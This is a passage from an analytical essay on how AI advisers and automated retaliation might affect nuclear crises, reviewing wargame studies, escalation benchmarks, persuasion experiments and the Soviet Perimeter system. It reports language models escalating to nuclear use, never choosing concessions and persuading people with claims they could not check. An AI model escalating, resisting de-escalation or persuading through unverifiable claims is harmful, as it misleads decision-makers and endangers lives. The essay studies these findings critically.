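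The simulated teams also barely disagreed in their discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the actions it chose. An official who asks such a model to argue as a dove and then as a hawk may therefore get much the same advice both times.

### Nuclear games with a deadline

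Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in the 21 nuclear crisis games of *AI Arms and Influence*. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation's random accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

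Nine games were open-ended, while 12 had a time limit that the models knew about. The results of games between different models changed sharply with a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. On Payne's scale, 125 marks nuclear signalling and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest level in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The published percentages imply that it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting a game against itself as two appearances. Deadlines did not make every model more escalatory. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without one.

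The deadlines may not have caused the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Payne built them into particular scenarios and acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. One deadline scenario concerned regime survival and another the fear of a first strike, so higher stakes could explain some of the difference.

A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure that officials face. The models were told when the game would end, but they did not have less time to think. A player about to lose on the last turn has little reason to fear retaliation, because there is no next turn, whereas real leaders have to live with what follows. The result is therefore weak evidence about the advice a hurried official would get, unless the official describes the crisis to the model as having a final moment after which defeat is permanent.

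### Asking models for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to real advice. Eight models each recommended a course of action to a named country in 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation. They could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. ERNIE 4.5 recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7 did so in 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 fell between the two.

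Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

GPT-5.2 was in both studies. It crossed the threshold of nuclear use in nine of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, giving the model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. A 1.9% chance on each turn would mean about a 26% chance of at least one use over 16 turns. The rest is probably due to the different situations, since models in Payne's games faced an escalating opponent and were often close to defeat.

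The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Two officials who consult the same system could receive opposite recommendations, and an official who wants support for a strike could keep asking until they get it. Staff could guard against this by asking several times and showing decision-makers the full range of answers.

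The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter describe, older models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. These differences are not necessarily flaws, because countries with different forces and enemies may need different strategies. Three models also recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

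These scenarios have no correct answers, so the rates don't show how much of the advice was bad. A nuclear threat could provoke a war or prevent one. The rates also may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced all those studied.

### Where the escalation comes from

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' reluctance to de-escalate to what they have read. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

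Models may also be more prone to escalate because developers train them further using human ratings of their answers. Panda and Reddie attribute this hypothesis to Payne and find it reasonable. But in Rivera's study, the model without this training escalated the most. That result is evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because it comes from a single model that is now outdated.

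In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the design of the games may cause the escalation. They had AI players act as two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first version and in a second, in which one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, which gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

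League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their games also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying separately whether players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu.

If goals do turn out to matter, the people who ask for advice will greatly influence how escalatory it is. An officer who asks how to force a rival out of disputed territory gives the AI an objective much like the one in League and Dawson's third game, while a colleague who asks how to end the crisis without losing the territory gives it a different one. Both may think they are getting independent advice.

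Elbaum and Panter showed that small changes to the instructions can reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Actions scored from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear escalation. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
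|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to work through de-escalation strategies before acting reduced the score much more.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation can be reduced, at least in one small model, but an officer who wanted aggressive options could presumably increase it. A lower escalation score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because the experiment did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives. A model that gave in to every demand could have had a very low score.

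In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations in which he supplied a model with military doctrine and historical cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. When nuclear weapons appeared, their use was usually limited and tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war. This is further evidence that the set-up matters, but it doesn't identify which part is responsible. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both the Rivera and Lamparth studies, said of the models' difficulty with de-escalation, "We don't really know why that is".

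### Playing a leader and advising one

A model that plays a leader carries out its own choices, but an official can reject a model's advice. Suppose a model escalates in 60% of crises, three times as often as the official in the earlier example, and recommends escalation at the same rate regardless of what the official is inclined to do. Then *u* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.4. With the same rates of yielding, the official's chance of escalating rises from 20% to just under 26%. A model that is very hawkish as a player could therefore have a modest effect as an adviser, as long as officials remain hard to persuade to use force.

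The difference also grows over several moves. When two models play each other, each responds to the other's last escalation, and a game can soon reach a point where nuclear use looks like the next step. If officials on both sides keep rejecting escalatory advice, the crisis may never reach that point.

An adviser can also influence people in a way that a player doesn't. Rautenbach points out that decision-support systems can shape how people frame a problem and which options they notice. An AI that lists five military responses and one diplomatic one may make force more likely without recommending anything. The formula doesn't capture this effect because the official may form an initial leaning only after reading the list.

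Panda and Reddie therefore warn against treating games between models as evidence about how humans would fight a war. League and Dawson agree that such games provide much more evidence about models than about people, but they think the models are worth studying in their own right because humans and AI may make future decisions together. To understand those joint decisions, researchers would have to study both the AI's answers and how people use them.

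### Live advice in a crisis game

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people live advice from a language model during a crisis game and measured how it changed their decisions. Some exercises come close. In *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), a committee of people and a committee run by GPT-4 managed the same Taiwan Strait crisis simultaneously, which allows a comparison but involves no advice. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis, so the AI was an opponent rather than an adviser. Tao's experiment tested advice, but Tao had fixed it in advance.

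A study of live advice could measure every term in the formula if it recorded players' leanings before the advice and included a comparison group without AI. Detecting a rise in escalation from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 independent decisions in each group. With teams of five making one decision per game, the study would need about 11,000 people. Lamparth and colleagues' 214 experts formed only 48 teams.

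Researchers could start more cheaply by collecting the recommendations that current models give in a set of crises, then showing them to individuals who each work through several of those crises. This would lose the back-and-forth of a real conversation, but researchers would no longer have to invent the advice.

### Biased advice between rivals

Economic games offer some evidence of how biased advice affects competitors. In Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, the advice came from a simple programmed rule, not a language model. In the first experiment, 107 people set prices between 10 and 100 in groups of three for ten rounds. The lowest price won each round, so players had a strong reason to undercut one another until prices reached 10. The algorithm recommended prices of around 55.

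People who received individual recommendations set starting prices about 7 points higher than those with no advice. This difference is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which considers differences only in the predicted direction. People who knew that their whole group had received the same recommendation did not start any higher. In both advised groups, prices then fell as players saw rivals undercut them. Prices ended at around 20 or below, compared with about 33 among people without advice, where a few players kept setting very high prices. The inflated advice still had some influence, because people rarely priced above it.

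In the second experiment, 129 people, again in groups of three, chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. Everyone earns more if all three hold back, but each player is tempted to produce extra. Some players received advice based on the best response to their rivals' last moves, while others received that advice minus 8.25 units. According to the fitted trends, players ended at about 21 units with the biased advice, 25 with the unbiased individual advice and 28 with none. The competitive equilibrium was 24.75 units, so the biased advice led players to hold back together and earn more without communicating.

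The bias lasted in the game that rewarded it but faded in the other, where following it meant losing. Officials in a crisis may get no such feedback, because if they mobilise on bad advice and a rival mobilises in response, the advice can look right.

Biased advice could also make a crisis safer. If both sides would be better off not mobilising but each fears that the other will, advisers that favour restraint might help both hold back, as the production advice did. In the price game, however, Rebholz and colleagues found some evidence that players abandoned shared advice faster than individual advice, possibly because knowing what rivals had been told made it easier to undercut them. A government that knows its rival's AI recommends waiting could similarly take advantage of the delay. But these players were competing for small bonuses and had no reason to fear one another.

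### An adviser that argues

Rebholz's players saw only a recommended number, whereas a language model can also argue for its recommendation and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive such arguments are. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

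Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

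The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

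This could be a serious problem in a crisis, when officials have little time to check a long list of claims. The drone operators and aircraft spotters in earlier experiments received a verdict with little or no argument, so the rates at which they yielded may understate how often people would yield to an adviser that argues its case. More persuasive advice could raise both *a* and *b* in the formula, which makes the direction of the advice even more important. A persuasive AI could prevent escalation by arguing for waiting as effectively as it could cause escalation by arguing for a strike.

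The results may not carry over fully to officials. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, while an official would normally ask for analysis. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policy questions with a stranger, and changing their minds had no consequences for them. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and officials should know a lot about the crisis they are managing.

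The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections or long policy debates, but an official who orders a strike an hour after talking to an AI acts before the effect has had time to fade.

Limiting the length of the AI's advice might help more. Officials could require it to give only the few claims on which its recommendation depends, so that staff have time to check each one. But when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to short, slow messages, it was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so officials would still need to check the claims.

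## Automated retaliation as a nuclear threat

An official can still refuse when an AI adviser argues for a nuclear strike. A government could remove that choice by programming a computer to launch when its sensors detect a particular act by a rival. Very few scholars recommend this, but it could make some threats more credible, because many nuclear threats are hard to believe when a human can refuse to carry them out.

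Suppose a nuclear power invades a neighbour and threatens to strike any country that comes to help. If a helper has nuclear weapons that would survive the strike, carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation, so the helper may conclude that the invader is bluffing. Allies can have similar doubts about promises of protection. Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". Using statistics and case studies, political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. They argue that this is because other governments don't believe the threats.

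### Tying hands and leaving something to chance

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat more believable. Sinking costs means paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. Tying hands means creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. The money spent on mobilisation is gone whether or not the leader fights, so spending it signals how much the leader cares without adding a reason to fight, whereas the penalty for backing down does add one. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but being able to do so also creates a greater risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which both methods could improve credibility when the costs were high.

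However, losing office is far less bad than nuclear war, so even a very public nuclear threat may not convince a rival. Thomas Schelling proposed another solution, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely to start unintentionally. Schelling compared this to two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. Nuclear brinkmanship works the same way, and the side that will tolerate more risk should win.

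The political scientists Pauly and McDermott use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba meant that ships might open fire. An American spy plane then strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the danger.

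But Pauly and McDermott point out that leaders still had to choose how to respond to these events, none of which forced anyone to launch a missile. In their view, brinkmanship works because each side knows that a frightened or humiliated leader might make an irrational choice. They make an exception for a doomsday machine, which would launch without a leader's decision.

### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In a crisis, swerving means backing down. In this table of invented payoffs, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

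| | B backs down | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs down** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each side does best if it stands firm and the other backs down, and worst if both stand firm. Schelling suggested that a driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. If driver B sees driver A do this, B has to choose between a payoff of −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing, so B should swerve.

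B has reason to back down even without being sure that the wheel is gone. Let *q* be the probability that A can't swerve, and suppose A swerves otherwise. Standing firm gives B an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, while backing down gives −*q*, so standing firm is better only if *q* is below 1%. Throwing away the wheel is disastrous, though, if B doesn't see it happen or has just thrown away its own.

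Governments have other ways to give up some control over nuclear launches, such as letting junior commanders launch or keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert, but these still require a person to decide to fire. An automated system would carry out its instructions regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers had designed it to take them into account.

### Threatening Britain over Estonia

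*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. It surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also reports how people reacted when Russia did not mention nuclear weapons.

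In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. All participants first read an ambiguous threat, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They answered questions about it and then read an explicit version, in which Putin said Russia would respond by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

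Half of the public respondents, chosen at random, read an explicit threat in which the launch would be automatic if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The other half read an explicit threat without automation. The MPs read both explicit versions in random order. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

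Automation made the public more likely to believe the threat. In the first study, it added 12.3 percentage points to their average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. It also raised the share who "strongly opposed" crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%. In the second study, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to give in was not statistically significant.

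The second study removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on belief therefore doesn't depend on that sentence. The MPs, who read the same milder wording, reacted differently:

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human control | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
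| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat made no significant difference to how likely the MPs thought a nuclear strike was, whether deliberate or accidental. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven MPs.

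Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates for the automated system, or thought that voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to it. Uncertainty alone would not change the decision of someone who only compares average risks, because an even chance of a 19% or a 59% risk averages out to a 39% risk. The MPs would also have to dislike not knowing the odds. They may also have expected a worse war once a computer had launched, because there would be nobody to talk out of a second strike. The survey would have missed this because it measured only the perceived chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be used.

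### Explicit threats and automated threats

Making the threat explicit had a separate effect. In the first study, 35% of the public thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one, averaging over both explicit versions. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also reduced support for military help that Putin had not forbidden.

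The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. People saw Russia as more threatening, were more willing to increase defence spending substantially and were less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to any of these effects, possibly because an explicit threat had already pushed the answers close to the end of the scale.

The evidence on making the threat explicit is weaker, because everyone read the ambiguous threat first. Seeing a second, more alarming version could itself change people's answers, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little distortion from asking the same people twice. The explicit versions also added confirmation from intelligence agencies, so any change in answers can't be attributed to the explicit nuclear threat alone.

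It is not clear whether making the threat explicit or automating it mattered more to the MPs. On the seven-point scale, explicitness increased opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points, and automation added 0.18. But the share of MPs who supported crossing the line fell by 4 percentage points when the threat was made explicit and by another 9 when it was automated.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made Russia's threats "more credible and effective". The first public study found both effects, but the second found a clear effect only on credibility, and the MP study found one only on effectiveness. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe the changes as modest and note that many people did not change their views.

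### What a rival has to believe

The argument that automation strengthens deterrence depends on four premises, each open to doubt: the rival knows about the system, believes it works, believes nobody can switch it off, and can still back down.

A secret system could ensure retaliation, but it can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. Announcing the system may not be enough, because a government could gain the same leverage by falsely claiming to have one, without risking an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the claim would be extremely hard to verify, since a government is unlikely to share source code that could reveal a weakness to its enemies. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning behind this result doesn't hold in every real case.

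Intelligence services might expose a bluff, which would damage the leader's reputation. A claim to have automated retaliation could also be easier to believe from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a rival need not be certain the claim is true to back down. But if a small probability is enough, a bluff works almost as well as a real machine and is much safer. A rival who realises this has more reason to doubt the claim. The experiments can't show how much this matters, because in their scenarios intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

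Real people also don't seem to yield as easily as B does in the game of chicken. In the first study, 45% of the public still supported crossing the line after an explicit threat, and they probably didn't all think the risk of disaster was below 1%. They may have considered abandoning an ally much worse than losing face.

The rival also has to believe that the system will launch if the line is crossed and won't launch otherwise, because backing down makes sense only if it reduces the risk. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if the line was crossed, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points if it wasn't. On these figures, automation made Russia seem more dangerous without making compliance seem any safer.

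Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could persuade the target to back down. Backing down would be reasonable if Russia then switched the system off, but the risk of an accident would remain if Russia left it on to protect the territory it had taken.

False alarms are a particular danger because the system in the scenario responds to early warnings. It would leave no role for an officer like Petrov, who judged that a 1983 Soviet satellite warning was false.

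A rival might also attack the system instead of complying with its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups could exploit a cyber vulnerability in the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. An automated system that seemed easy to disable could therefore tempt a rival to strike first.

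Even if the system works, people have to build it, turn it on and perhaps decide not to override it. A leader who can switch it off has a choice, so a rival can still doubt that the leader would let it destroy the country. The threat may be somewhat more believable than a threat to order a strike, since failing to intervene could be easier, especially with only minutes to decide. Removing the override would strengthen the threat, but the leader could not then stop a launch after a false alarm. Many leaders would be reluctant to give up that much control, and a rival may doubt that this leader has done so.

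Finally, the rival must be able to comply. Britain can't comply on its own if the system responds to missiles or aircraft from any NATO country. A pilot might also cross the line by mistake, or NATO might already have aircraft in the air when it learns of the system. A human opponent could accept an apology or agree to wait while the aircraft turned back, but a computer would do so only if someone had programmed it to. Doubts about the other premises weaken the threat, but a rival that cannot comply may face a nuclear strike however credible the threat is.

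### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest historical case is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials had to activate the system, which then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link had failed, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

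Perimeter was only partly automatic, because a person in the bunker still made the final decision. Pauly and McDermott say that the Russians "came closest" to building an automatic retaliation system, a more careful description than "doomsday machine". Schwartz and Horowitz say only that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

Perimeter also had a different purpose from the system in the Estonia scenario. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so Perimeter addressed their ability to retaliate rather than whether others believed they were willing to. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has much less to lose by striking back, so its threat to do so is fairly believable even with people in control. An invader's threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is less believable because the invader still has almost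 everything to lose.

Perimeter's conditions were also safer, and the United States could comply with them by not attacking. A false satellite warning like the one in 1983 would not have been enough, because the system required both an explosion and a broken link to the leadership. These could have occurred together without an American attack, for instance if a nuclear accident coincided with a communications failure, but the official in the bunker could then have refused to launch.

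Perimeter shows that the Soviet Union was willing to automate part of its nuclear retaliation. It is much weaker evidence that automation deters, because the Soviet Union had many other ways to retaliate and the United States may never have intended to attack. It also doesn't show that automation would help a government seize territory.

Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own automated retaliation system, partly because new weapons leave leaders less time to respond to a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose this and recommend forces that can better survive an attack. Such forces would give a government that fears losing its leaders much less reason to automate, but they would do little to discourage one that wants to use automation for conquest.

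An agreement to ban automated launch would have similar limits. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Schwartz and Horowitz support a binding agreement, although they think compliance would be extremely difficult or impossible to verify.

### A leader who is known to follow AI advice

A leader could keep control of nuclear weapons but become known for doing what an AI adviser recommends. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this reputation would make the leader's threats more believable, so the comparison with an automated system is an inference.

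A rival would need to estimate three things: the chance *f* that the leader follows the AI, the chance *r* that the AI recommends a nuclear strike after the rival crosses the line, and the chance *h* that the leader would strike without its advice. If these are independent:

P(strike) = *f*·*r* + (1 − *f*)·*h*

A reputation for following the AI makes the threat more credible only if *r* is greater than *h*. Suppose the leader follows the AI half the time and would otherwise strike in 10% of cases. If the AI recommends a strike in 60% of cases, the overall chance of a strike rises to 35%. If it recommends a strike in only 2% of cases, the chance falls to 6%. The models Jensen and colleagues tested recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers, so a leader known to obey one of them might find it harder to make a nuclear threat credible.

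The rival would also have to know what advice the AI was likely to give. If the leader used a commercially available model, the rival could test it on the same crisis, though the answer might vary between attempts. If the government had trained its own model, the rival would have to guess, and the government could exaggerate how aggressive the model's advice was. Even a leader who had always followed the AI's advice might ignore it when the decision was about nuclear war.

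An AI that usually advised restraint could weaken a threat in another way. If Pauly and McDermott are right that rivals fear a leader's anger or humiliation, a leader known to defer to a calm, predictable adviser would be less frightening. The same leader would be less dangerous after an accident and could still negotiate.

The Soviet Union's experience with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike, is a warning about relying on such a system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased assessments contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. People remained in control of the weapons throughout. A rival could not have avoided this danger by respecting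 a red line, because the Soviet Union was reacting to an exercise.
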